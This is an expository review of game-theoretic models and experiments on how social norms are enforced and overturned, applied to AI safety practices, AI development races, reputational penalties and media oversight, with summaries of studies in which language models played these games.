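So far, everyone has ranked the two norms in the same way. In the simulations by Helbing and colleagues, the two groups have opposite preferences, and the rule for switching explains how a committed 20% minority could prevail over a half-hearted majority. People earn *A* for matching the person they meet and *B* for doing what they prefer. If a share *s* of the people around you behave as you prefer, you do better by giving in when

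*B* / *A* < 1 − 2*s*

With *B* at half of *A*, people give in when fewer than a quarter of those around them behave as they would like. When the minority won, only 22% of the population had begun with the majority's preferred behaviour, just under that limit. This might happen in a profession that has followed a strict rule for years and where most members have privately tired of it. It does not resemble critics trying to introduce a rule that nobody follows yet.

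In the simulations with punishment, agreement is harder to reach because people value their own preference (*B* = 1.2) more than agreement (*A* = 1). Without punishment, they would each act on their own preference. Helbing and colleagues compared two rules for whom to punish. Under behaviour-based punishment, people punish anyone who currently acts differently from them. Under preference-based punishment, they punish anyone who acts against their private preference, even if they have given in and now act that way themselves.

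Behaviour-based punishment works like a larger reward for agreement. People now give in when *B* is less than (1 − 2*s*) × (*A* + *C* + *F*), where *C* is what the punisher gives up to punish and *F* is the fine. Each person who gives in also switches to punishing the remaining holdouts, so the pressure on them grows. Under preference-based punishment, people who give in keep punishing the behaviour they have adopted. The pressure therefore stays divided in the same proportion as the preferences, and no common norm emerged in a population split 60 to 40.

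Both kinds of punishment helped the larger group in these simulations because both sides punished equally hard. If members of a strict minority punish according to their preferences, they keep up some pressure to check even after they stop checking themselves, as the worked example assumed. If they punish according to their own behaviour instead, those who stop checking start to punish colleagues who still check, which helps to end the norm.

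People may also punish only when they feel that most of their neighbours agree with them. Helbing and colleagues tried a version in which pressure weakens as more neighbours act differently. By their formula, a person applies 93% of full pressure when one neighbour in ten deviates, 19% when half do, and less than 1% when eight in ten do. People in this simulation followed their own preferences for a long time, until a few random changes of behaviour gave one side a local majority. That majority began to punish, and its norm spread to the whole population. This happened only when people interacted with a small neighbourhood, since chance rarely produces a majority in a large group. A minority that favours a strict norm and is spread thinly through a firm would therefore do better to win over one department first.

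When the researchers cut the maximum pressure to a quarter after a norm had formed, people drifted back to their own preferences over a surprisingly long period. For a while, the norm would have looked healthy to an observer, despite hardly any enforcement.

### Winning without punishment

A minority may not need to punish anyone if the majority doesn't mind complying. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls this the minority rule, and the standard example is kosher food. People who keep kosher will drink only kosher soft drinks, while everyone else will drink either kind. A manufacturer who finds it simpler to make a single version therefore makes the kosher one, although only a tiny share of Americans keep kosher.

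Suppose 3% of people insist on a strict rule and are spread evenly through the population. About 11% of households of four contain at least one such person. If each household goes along with its strictest member, and four households share a meal, 39% of these meals follow the strict rule. If one caterer serves four such gatherings with a single menu, 86% of these menus follow it.

The physicist Serge Galam reached a related result with models in which people meet in small groups and everyone adopts the majority view of their group, except for inflexible people, who never change. With groups of three and inflexible people on one side only, that side wins from any starting point if the inflexible make up more than about 17% of the population. If they make up 10%, support for their view settles at about 11.5% unless something else first raises it above 43.5%. Unlike Taleb's soft-drink buyers,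 who don't care either way, the flexible people in Galam's models change their minds.

The minority rule could apply to some precautions with AI. If one client in thirty refuses any report that doesn't disclose the use of a chatbot, a consulting firm may find it easier to put the disclosure in every report. The firm is less likely to check every figure for every client, because checking takes an afternoon and can be sold as a separate service. An AI company that has to run a safety test for one demanding customer might as well share the result with all its customers, but if that customer wants a weaker model, the company can sell one to that customer alone. The rule stops working when it becomes cheaper to serve strict customers separately than to meet their standard for everyone, or if the strict people all live or work in the same place.

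### Hidden opinion

In the models so far, people respond to what others do. They may be wrong about what others think. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, model a choice between openly supporting a new norm (*x* = 1), openly supporting the old one (*x* = −1) and staying silent (*x* = 0). People choose the option with the highest value of

*b* × *x* − *c* × |*x*| + *k*₁ × *y* × *x* + *k*₂ × *ỹ* × *x*

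Here *b* is the material benefit of the new norm, *c* is the cost of taking a public position, *y* is the person's private attitude and *ỹ* is their guess at the average attitude of others. Both *y* and *ỹ* range from −1 to 1. *k*₁ is the weight on the discomfort of acting against one's own view, and *k*₂ is the weight on the influence of other people's views. In tight cultures *k*₁ is small and *k*₂ is large.

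Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee privately favours stricter rules on AI (*y* = 0.6) but thinks colleagues oppose them (*ỹ* = −0.5). The new norm brings no material benefit, and speaking either way reduces the payoff by 0.2. In a loose office, with a weight of 0.8 on the employee's own view and 0.2 on colleagues' perceived view, speaking up for the rules is worth 0.18, so the employee does. In a tight office, with the weights swapped, speaking up for the rules is worth −0.48 and speaking against them is worth 0.08, so the employee publicly opposes a norm they privately want. If the employee learned that colleagues on average favoured the rules (*ỹ* = 0.5), speaking up for them in the tight office would be worth 0.32.

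After each choice, people adjust their attitudes and their guesses about others. The guesses lag behind because people can't see that someone has changed their mind until that person acts differently. In the simulations, this lag produced pluralistic ignorance even when nobody lied or kept silent. The gap between real and perceived opinion grew larger in loose societies than in tight ones, but closed sooner. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand recommend publicising the benefits of the new norm in loose cultures and making it safer to speak in tight ones, through anonymity or legal protection. If AI companies are tight about public dissent, protecting whistleblowers should help more there than surveying staff about their views.

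The speed depends on how often people face the choice. For a choice people face several times a day, such as recycling, the paper equates 500 steps of the simulation with 50 to 100 days. For exposure to arguments about abortion, which may come weekly or monthly, the same 500 steps take 10 to 40 years. Office workers may decide every day whether to check a chatbot's answers, but a company decides whether to release a major model only a few times a year, so its staff have far fewer occasions to see where their colleagues stand. The model also assumes that the new norm is never more burdensome than the old one, which is doubtful for strict rules on AI. When the new norm offered no benefit, it survived only where people had been weakly attached to the old one.

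Fear of disapproval can turn private opponents of a norm into its enforcers. The 2024 review by Gavrilets and colleagues describes a model by Damon Centola and co-authors in which people who comply under pressure may also punish others to avoid suspicion. In this model, a small group can set off a cascade of this false enforcement until nearly everyone complies. Converting the false enforcers into true believers can make the norm collapse. False enforcers punish because others do, but believers punish only when they see a need, and they see none when everyone complies.

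Even people who are honest about their views may act on them late. In Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023), in *Social Norms and Social Change*, people want to do the right thing and also to act like everyone else, while the right thing keeps changing. The share of each new change that shows up at once in average conduct is

(1 − *α*) × *β* / (1 − *α* × *β*)

where *α* is the weight on conformity and *β* measures how good people's information is, with both between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, conduct makes only a third of the necessary adjustment. Better information, with *β* at 0.8, raises this to two thirds. The lag works in both directions. If chatbots suddenly become less reliable at some task, people will check too little, and if they become more reliable, people will go on checking too much. Since the models change every few months, conduct may never catch up, which gives some formal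 support to Baronchelli's worry about speed.

### Harsh penalties for small breaches

A strict minority also has to choose how severely to punish minor offences. In a 2015 model by the economists Moti Michaeli and Daniel Spiro, people weigh the penalty for departing from a norm against the discomfort of departing from their own view. If small departures bring a heavy penalty and larger ones bring little more, people tend to comply fully or ignore the norm altogether. If the penalty starts small and grows steeply, they tend to compromise.

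An invented example shows why. A firm's norm is to spend four hours checking a report. One employee would rather skip one hour and another would rather skip all four, and each loses 1 point for every hour of unwanted checking. Suppose the penalty for skipping *x* hours is 1.5 × √*x* points. The first employee would lose 1.5 points by skipping one hour but only 1 point by complying fully, so they check for the full four hours. The second would lose 3 points by skipping all four hours, 4 by complying fully and more than 3 by skipping only some of the hours, so they check nothing. If the penalty is 0.25 × *x*² points instead, the first employee skips one hour and the second skips two, so neither complies fully but the second now does half the checking.

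Critics who condemn any use of a chatbot as severely as careless use are applying the first kind of penalty. They will probably win over people who hardly used one, but heavy users have little reason to become somewhat more careful, since they would still face almost all of the criticism. This result depends on how discomfort grows. Under other assumptions, the people who disagree most with the norm are the ones who conform.

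### Unequal power to punish

In most of these models, everyone has the same power to hurt everyone else. Noblit and Hadfield consider a newcomer who follows a different norm and can punish much harder than the rest. They conclude that other people will switch to the newcomer's norm only if quarrelling with the newcomer hurts them more than quarrelling with all their other neighbours. In a group of 20, if a person loses 1 point in each ordinary quarrel and the two norms are equally burdensome to follow, the newcomer has to be able to take away more than 18 points.

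Starting the fight must also be worthwhile for the newcomer, who faces 19 opponents at once. If the group has a 90% chance of surviving each round, the gains last for an average of nine more rounds, so the new norm has to improve each person's payoff by more than about 2.1 points a round. Unlike Boyd and Richerson's condition, this one depends on the benefit to the group, so a norm that wins in this way is better for the group than the one it replaces.

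Noblit and Hadfield call their assumptions "highly restrictive". The extra power must come from following the new norm, and the individual must have it without help from allies. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer can easily hurt an AI company more than its critics can, but that power doesn't come from being careful with AI. Among AI companies, the less careful may even have more power, if the company that releases models fastest earns the most money to spend against its opponents. Noblit and Hadfield expect that coordinated punishment would make their conditions easier to meet. They also warn that if the two norms affect people differently, the winning norm may benefit only the side that won.

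Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, treat power more broadly, as anything from numbers and money to moral persuasion. When two groups with incompatible preferences meet in their model, each may keep its own customs, or one may adopt the other's. Sometimes behavior jumps from one equilibrium to another, which they call a revolutionary transition. Current trends are a poor guide to which group will win. In one simulation, resistance in the weaker group grew at first and then fell to almost nothing.

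| Model | Share the strict side needs | What drives the change | What would stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly punishment and metanorms | One reliable punisher in 20 can deter offences that are likely to be seen | Fear of punishment, including for looking away | Punishers tire of paying for a benefit that others share |
| Committed minority | About 10% if switching is free and the other side has no committed members | Repeated contact with people who never switch | Equally committed opponents, or a cost of switching |
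| Coordination with unequal payoffs | From none to 44% in the example where the new norm pays more; 67% where it pays less | Losses from being out of step | A fall in the payoff of the new norm |
| Pressure to conform in tight and loose groups | Over half before conformity helps the new norm | A better payoff at first, then conformity | Too much conformity early on, or too little to hold a costly norm later |
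| Incompatible preferences | More than 75% already behaving strictly, if agreement is worth twice as much as one's own preference | Wish to match others, and punishment of those who differ | Weaker group pressure, after a delay |
| Minority rule | About 17% in Galam's groups of three; a few per cent where compliance is nearly free | Inflexibility on one side and indifference on the other | A cheap way to serve the strict separately |
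| Hidden opinion | No fixed share; supporters may already be a majority | People discover what others think, or speaking becomes safer | High costs of speaking, or strong attachment to the old norm |
| Harsh penalties for small breaches | Not specified, since the norm already exists | Mild dissenters give in | Strong dissenters stop complying at all |
| Unequal power to punish | One person, if that person can hurt others more than the rest of the group can | Fear of the powerful individual | Loss of the extra power, or a fight that costs more than the new norm returns |

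## Models of reputational penalties in an AI race

An AI company that spends longer on safety may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Since 2019, The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and various co-authors have modelled this competition as a race between development teams. Their models use evolutionary game theory, like several of the general models of enforcement, but are designed for AI. The researchers did not fit the models to data on real companies, so the numbers below illustrate incentives but do not estimate their size.

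### One round of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model two teams that need many rounds of work to reach a breakthrough. In each round, a team either acts safely, at a cost *c*, or acts unsafely, avoiding that cost and moving *s* times as fast. The teams divide the round's income from AI products, *b*, in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish also wins a large prize, which the teams share if they finish together. But unsafe conduct may cause a disaster, in which case the team responsible loses everything it has earned.

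This example leaves out the prize and the disaster for now and uses *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. Two safe teams each take 2 and pay 1 for safety, so each keeps 1. Two unsafe teams each keep 2. If only one team is unsafe, it takes 60% of the income (1.5 / 2.5), or 2.4. The safe team takes 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after paying for safety.

Acting unsafely therefore gains a team 1.4 whatever its rival does: it gets 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. In general the gain is

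*c* + *b* × (*s* − 1) / [2 × (*s* + 1)]

A team gains 1.4 per round from unsafe conduct, of which 1 is the saved cost of safety and 0.4 comes from a larger market share. The expected penalty per round has to exceed 1.4 to deter this conduct. If critics discover it only one time in four, each discovery has to cost the team more than 5.6. That is more than the entire market's income for the round, so a boycott would have to continue past that round to deter unsafe conduct.

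In the model, an unsafe team that critics expose earns nothing in that round, and a safe rival takes all the income. With the figures above, this penalty deters a team with a safe rival from being unsafe if the chance of exposure is above 58%. If the rival is unsafe, the threshold is only 43%, because a safe team can gain the rival's customers when critics expose it.

Two unsafe teams also earn more than two safe ones in this round (2 each instead of 1). The teams have no shared interest in a safety norm until the risk of disaster is included, because their payoffs do not count harm to the public.

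### What the prize and the risk of disaster change

Suppose the prize is 10,000, two safe teams would take 100 rounds to win it, and a team that always acts unsafely has a 60% chance of disaster. An unsafe team then finishes in two thirds of the time and takes the whole prize from a safe rival, as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains. The race model gives these payoffs:

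| Team's conduct | Rival's conduct | One round, without prize or disaster | Average per round, with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 61 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 31 |

The necessary penalty rises from 1.4 a round to about 10 if the rival is safe and about 30 if the rival is unsafe. But two safe teams now do much better than two unsafe ones, so a penalty large enough to make both act safely would benefit them both.

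Losing customers is too small a penalty to achieve this. An unsafe team that critics exposed in every round, and that sold nothing before the finish, would still average 60 against a safe rival, compared with 51 for acting safely. Han and colleagues likewise found that the outcome of a short race stays the same if a team loses its income in every round after it is caught acting unsafely. A boycott would have to threaten the prize itself, for example by continuing after the system is finished.

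Whether individual and collective interests conflict depends on the risk of disaster, *r*. When the prize dwarfs the income from each round, there are three zones:

- If *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safety prevails, and the teams are better off for it.
- If *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, unsafe conduct prevails, and the teams are better off for that.
- Between these values, unsafe conduct prevails although the teams would all be better off acting safely.

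With *s* at 1.5, the boundaries are 78% and 33%. The lower one comes from comparing two safe teams with two unsafe ones. Each pair shares the prize, but the unsafe pair wins it *s* times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − *r*, so both teams do better if both are safe when *s* × (1 − *r*) is below 1. The upper boundary is the risk at which safe and unsafe conduct have the same expected payoff for a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

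Han and colleagues measure welfare by the racing teams' average payoff. A 30% chance of disaster falls in the zone where unsafe development gives the teams a higher payoff, but few people outside the industry would accept that risk if the disaster could harm them. The zones were the same in short races when all the teams shared the damage, but that version still leaves out harm to the public. Someone who also counted the public's losses would want safety at much lower levels of risk.

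Adding competitors makes safety harder to sustain because at least one team is more likely to act unsafely and win. The zone of conflict therefore grows, and the zone where safety prevails disappears. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

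In a long race, income from each round matters more because the prize is distant. Safe conduct prevails when the risk of disaster is 60%, and a higher chance of being caught discourages unsafe conduct at lower risks too. By this reasoning, reputational penalties should affect a company that depends on current sales more than one that expects a decisive breakthrough soon.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play this race in pairs, with the same payoffs per round as in the worked example and a prize of 100. The highest possible risk of disaster was 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered hypothesis, participants did not act more safely at 90% than at 60%. In exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to act unsafely when their rival had just done so, and tended to act unsafely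 more often when they were behind. A penalty that restrained one company might therefore help restrain its rivals too. However, these associations may not be causal, and participants had no way to punish each other.

### Punishing rivals, and voluntary commitments

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can punish unsafe rivals. A team might report misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refuse to collaborate. Punishment slows both teams. Suppose it reduces an unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The safe team takes the lead if its own speed falls from 1 to 0.7, but if its speed falls to 0, the rival still wins, though later than it would have without the punishment.

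In the paper's model, punishment strong enough to stop both teams makes safety prevail throughout the zone of conflict, provided the prize is large enough. But effective punishment that burdens the punisher little also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where the teams would gain from speed. Rewarding safe teams, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoids this problem.

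*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which only broken promises are punished. Each team first decides whether to pledge safe conduct, and the pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. If one team then breaks the pledge, the other team or an outside institution can slow that team down. Nobody punishes a team that openly refuses to pledge, but in the main version of the model, teams that would have pledged respond to a refusal by acting unsafely themselves.

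The table above shows why this can work. A team that refuses to pledge now faces an unsafe rival, so it averages 31 instead of 61. Two teams that keep their pledges average 51 each, minus the cost of pledging, so refusing is no longer attractive. A team that pledges and then cheats would still average 61 if its rival let it, so the arrangement depends on a credible threat of punishment.

In the simulations, openly unsafe teams were most common when risk was low. Teams that pledged to act safely and punished those that broke the pledge were most common in the lower-risk part of the zone of conflict. At high risk, most teams acted safely without a pledge. Compared with punishing all unsafe conduct, commitments allowed more risk-taking at low risk. They also led to less unsafe conduct in the zone of conflict when punishing others set the punisher back heavily, although some teams then pledged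 and cheated. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

This is an argument for critics of AI companies to focus on broken promises instead of condemning every risky release. They also wouldn't need to know how dangerous a technology is before deciding whether to punish. But a real company could escape punishment by promising very little. And in the model, refusal is unattractive because careful teams become careless, which could endanger the public, whose losses the model leaves out.

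### Media coverage as a penalty

The race models assume that someone finds out about unsafe conduct. Two models from 2025 examine who finds out and whether users pay attention.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models populations of developers and users. Developers make safe or unsafe products, and safe ones cost more to make. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media investigate, and their verdict on a developer is correct with probability *q*, but users must pay for it. Bad media are free, but their verdicts are in effect coin tosses. The penalty for unsafe development is the loss of users who heed a warning.

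Let *x* be the share of users who follow good media, *v* a developer's income when a user adopts its product, and *k* the extra cost of safety. The model's payoffs imply that safe development is worthwhile for a developer only if

*x* × (2*q* − 1) × *v* > *k*

Users who follow bad media drop out of the formula because bad media are no more accurate than a coin toss, so these users are as likely to punish a safe developer as an unsafe one. In the paper's main example, *v* is 0.4, *k* is 0.1 and good media are right 90% of the time, so at least 31% of users must follow good media for safety to be the better choice for developers. If good media were right only 70% of the time, the share would need to be 63%. At 60% accuracy, developers would do better by being unsafe even if every user followed good media.

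Safe development therefore fails if reports are too unreliable or safety is too expensive. It also fails if information costs users too much, since too few will then pay for it. In the simulations, with all other values kept as in the main example, cooperation collapsed when the price of information rose above about 0.35 or the extra cost of safety rose above about 0.25.

Even when none of these conditions holds, the penalty weakens as more developers become safe. A user in the example gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.1 for a good report. Once more than about 82% of developers are safe, users do better by adopting every product without buying reports. Unsafe developers then return, reports become worth buying again, and the cycle repeats. If fewer than about 41% of developers are safe, users do better by avoiding AI altogether than by paying for reports.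 Developers then have no customers to lose and no reason to pay for safety. Of the roughly 1.2 million starting points tried, 38.6% ended in this collapse. Smaller simulated populations, in which individuals occasionally tried another strategy at random, could recover.

The harm in this model falls on the user who chose the product. The model therefore fits a chatbot that gives its users bad medical advice much better than one that helps a criminal defraud strangers, since the criminal has no reason to stop using it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out wider social harm. They also leave out biased media and users who hear conflicting reports. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and can monitor its products themselves, which may be realistic when a firm uses a chatbot every day but less so when the dangers are hidden.

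Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add regulators and treat journalists and other commentators as people with interests of their own. A commentator can investigate or guess. Investigating is worthwhile only if

(share of users who listen) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (reward for being right + loss for being wrong) > cost of investigating

In the model, if everyone listens and half of all guesses are wrong, commentators gain more from investigating than guessing only when the reward for accuracy and the loss for error together exceed twice the cost of investigating. When the rewards for accuracy are too low, accurate reporting disappears and unsafe development increases. When commentators investigate developers, safe development and public trust can spread without effective regulation, and regulators stop enforcing because little unsafe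 development remains. If commentators investigate the regulators instead, safety still depends on regulators enforcing the rules.

### Language models as players

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles in single-round games, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in some and Mistral Large in others. As the equations predict, the model playing the commentator investigated when the reputational reward was high enough. When it investigated developers, they mostly acted safely and the regulators did not enforce.

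The language models matched the predictions less well when commentators investigated regulators. The equations predicted that regulators would enforce under many conditions, but the models playing regulators mostly did not, and those playing developers were unsafe more often than predicted. Even the successful predictions are weak support for the theory. The equations describe populations that gradually copy successful strategies, and a single round leaves no time for copying. The instructions also described each model's role and listed every payoff, so the model could reach the predicted answer by reading them.

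Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had more recent language models play repeated rounds of the race itself. For two players, the equations predict that players will always act unsafely when the maximum risk of disaster is 10%. At 60%, they predict that players will start unsafely and then copy their rival, and at 90% that they will start safely and then copy. The seven model versions tested followed no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe conduct reacted differently to risk and to their rivals, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated payoffs, so their choices may reflect these errors as much as strategy.

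### Few companies, disputed safety and interested accusers

The race models typically follow 100 teams that copy more successful teams, but the few companies at the frontier can anticipate how the others will react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that care only about profit and can speed up or pause at any time. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this danger is small, both race. When it is large, mutual restraint is stable and mutual racing is not. In between, either can be stable, and a norm could matter most there by shaping what each company expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies hide their latest capabilities, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds.

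Restraint may thus be easier with few companies than the population models suggest. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) reaches a compatible conclusion about ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. In its model, people are more likely to follow them when the group is small, compliance is cheap and the perceived risk of failure is high. Extra safety testing at a leading AI company may meet the conditions on group size and perceived risk, but it is often expensive.

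*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review by Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), criticises the common assumption that one winner takes everything, since several AI systems may coexist in different markets. If so, the prize is smaller and lost sales matter more, which would strengthen reputational penalties. The review's open questions include how public scandals change developers' incentives.

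All these models also assume that there is a correct answer about which conduct is safe, and that any media errors about it are random. But informed people disagree about whether a given release is dangerous, and their disagreement may have little to do with how carefully the company tested it. Suppose half of all users trust critics who condemn every powerful model, and the other half trust commentators who approve of them all. A company then loses half its customers whether or not it tests. In the media model, this gives companies no more incentive to test than if media judged each release by a coin toss.

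In the race models, only safe teams punish, and they punish only unsafe rivals. Han and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that a real company might also sabotage a competitor just to get ahead. In the worked round, a safe team gains 2.4 when critics expose its unsafe rival, because it takes over the whole market. An unsafe team would gain 1.6 if a false accusation drove away all of a safe rival's customers, more than the 1.4 it gains by neglecting safety. Companies of both kinds therefore have a motive to accuse each other. The experiment by Chen and colleagues on rebukes from interested parties suggests that the public might discount such accusations. If it does, rivals will be among a company's least effective critics, even though they are best placed to judge its conduct.

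## Experiments on who punishes whom, and with what effect

The models depend on empirical facts about people, such as whether strict people punish more and whether the people they punish give in. Researchers have tested several of these assumptions with volunteers, in experiments on hygiene, money and invented tasks. None of the experiments below involved AI, so applying their results to AI is again an inference.

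### Complaints and protests

*Can Asymmetric Punishment Explain Norm Changes?*, an online experiment with 1,023 Swiss adults, replicated for handwashing the asymmetry found in earlier survey experiments by Strimling and colleagues. People punished someone less hygienic more strongly than someone more hygienic. But the protests were nearly as intense as the complaints, which could weaken this pressure.

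Protests could stop a norm from changing by discouraging complaints. In the worked example, 20% of an office complain about half of the unchecked work they see, and the other 80% tease careful colleagues 5% of the time. If protests led the strict colleagues to complain about only a fifth of the unchecked work they see, lax and careful people would face the same 0.04 chance of punishment, and the norm would stop moving. A survey would still find the asymmetry, because the strict colleagues would still punish four times as often as everyone else.

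Even if complaints continue, people who protest them may not change their conduct. Suppose half of the people who receive a complaint argue back and carry on as before, while the other half, and all careful people who are teased, switch conduct after each punishment. About 56% of the office then ends up careful instead of 71%. Onlookers who hear a complaint and an equally heated reply may also conclude that the rule is in dispute.

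However, an intense protest doesn't necessarily cancel a complaint, because people can argue back and still wash their hands the next time. The Swiss researchers conclude only that asymmetric punishment may drive norm change and that protests may lead to stability. Comparing the intensity of punishment and protests cannot show which has the larger effect.

Experiments with money give more direct evidence that retaliation matters. In a public goods game, each player receives some money and can keep it or pay it into a pot that benefits everyone equally. In many versions, players can then pay to fine one another. Strimling and Eriksson (2014) review these experiments in *Regulating the regulation* and find that fines generally raise contributions. But fines cost both sides money, and the evidence that they leave groups better off is only tentative and applies only after several rounds. In one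 experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis, the benefit could disappear when punished players were able to retaliate.

In some countries, players also often fine people who contribute a lot, and fines then tend not to raise contributions. This is a problem for any theory in which only lax people have much to fear from punishment. An engineer who insists on more testing than anyone else at an AI company may face a similar risk.

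### How large a committed minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a minority is needed to overturn a norm. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% in simulations to 40% in observational studies. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and those of their partners, and did not know the size of their group.

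Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who kept using a different name. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name spread.

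The change is so abrupt because players choose names based on their memory of recent partners. A model in which players choose the best name given their last dozen or so partners correctly predicted 80% of choices. Suppose only the minority uses the new name. The chance that more than half of a player's last 12 partners used it is about 1 in 1,500 if the minority is 15% of the group, and about 1 in 70 if it is 25%. Each player who then switches makes the next switch more likely.

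Centola and colleagues caution that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the minority needed is larger when people remember more of their past encounters, but still well below half. It is only slightly larger when people are biased towards the established convention.

A naming convention works equally well whichever name everyone adopts, but a safety precaution such as checking a chatbot's figures still takes an afternoon when the whole office does it. An analyst whose colleagues all check carefully may be more tempted to skip the work, because they will probably catch the mistakes. Andrighetto and Vriens note that expecting others to follow a convention can be enough for people to follow it themselves, whereas a burdensome norm also depends on expected disapproval or sanctions.

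In the naming game, partners also lost money whenever they chose a different name from a confederate in the minority, so the confederates could put pressure on them without having to punish anyone. An analyst who checks their own reports causes a careless colleague no such loss, and so puts little pressure on that colleague unless they also complain. Real critics may also tire, whereas the confederates never gave up.

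The 25% figure is therefore a better guide for AI norms whose main benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing, such as a common format for publishing safety tests. It is a poor guide to how many people would have to refuse to release an untested model before others refused too.

### When the first to change pay for it

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a norm that cost people money if they abandoned it before others did. They divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Everyone initially earned more from blue. A student whose choice didn't match their partner's lost money, and lost more if most of the group was choosing the other colour.

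One at a time, at random, students then began to earn more from green, until green was better for everyone. They all knew how this process worked. The researchers calculated the tipping point for leaving blue, which they call the tipping threshold, as

0.5 − 0.5 × *b* / *p*

where *b* is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the largest penalty for a mismatch. At this share, even students who think that their own choice will influence nobody do better by switching. The researchers predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below 35% and would otherwise stay with blue, because too few people would be willing to go first.

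| Condition | Threshold | Groups that changed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger gain from one's preferred colour | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 |
| Public information about what most people preferred | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
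| Reward for those who chose the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 |
| Faster feedback about others' choices | 43% | 1 |

The prediction was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. The students who set their own penalties are the most relevant to sanctions, because they could have made change easy by choosing low penalties. Most of these groups stayed with blue even when nearly everyone wanted green. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* explains that students who still preferred blue chose high penalties at first, and students who preferred green then raised their own penalties to avoid the losses of a messy transition.

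Something similar could happen at an AI company where the norm is to release models quickly. Employees who privately want longer testing may still criticise a colleague who holds up a release, because they would rather avoid the disruption of a half-finished change of norm. Publishing the results of a staff poll might help these employees act together, as polls helped the students. Before the poll, students already knew roughly how many others preferred green, but not whether those others were ready to act. Faster feedback, by contrast, led to fewer attempts at change, probably because the first students to switch quickly saw that most others had not followed.

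Even in groups that changed, most of the students who switched early would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue. They tended to dislike conformity and to be more willing to take risks.

This experiment resembles a safety precaution more than the naming game does, but green eventually paid more for everyone. Andreoni and colleagues did not test a norm that always pays less than the old one. For such a norm, *b* is negative and their formula puts the threshold above half, as does the coordination model by De and colleagues.

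### When punishment backfires

Punishment can also lead people to harm their whole group. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, altered the public goods game so that contributing was wasteful. For every dollar a player paid in, each of the four group members received 20 cents, so the group lost 20 cents. Average contributions were 0.7 units a round among players who could not punish one another and 3.4 among those who could. The higher contributions reduced the earnings of each player in the groups with punishment by 10.8 units over the whole game, not counting what they spent on punishment. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it.

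The researchers then asked 115 other people how appropriate each contribution was, and paid them for matching the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Thirty of the raters had seen the record of a real game with punishment, and the more punishment they had seen, the more strongly they condemned contributing nothing. The sample is small, but the result fits the evidence that bystanders treat punishment as a sign that an act was wrong.

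Contributing may have seemed right to the players because it looked generous. A safety precaution can likewise look responsible whether or not it reduces any risk. People might therefore enforce a rule requiring a long safety report for every AI product just as firmly if nobody reads the reports. Punishers in the experiment were also safe from revenge, because players could not easily tell who had fined them.

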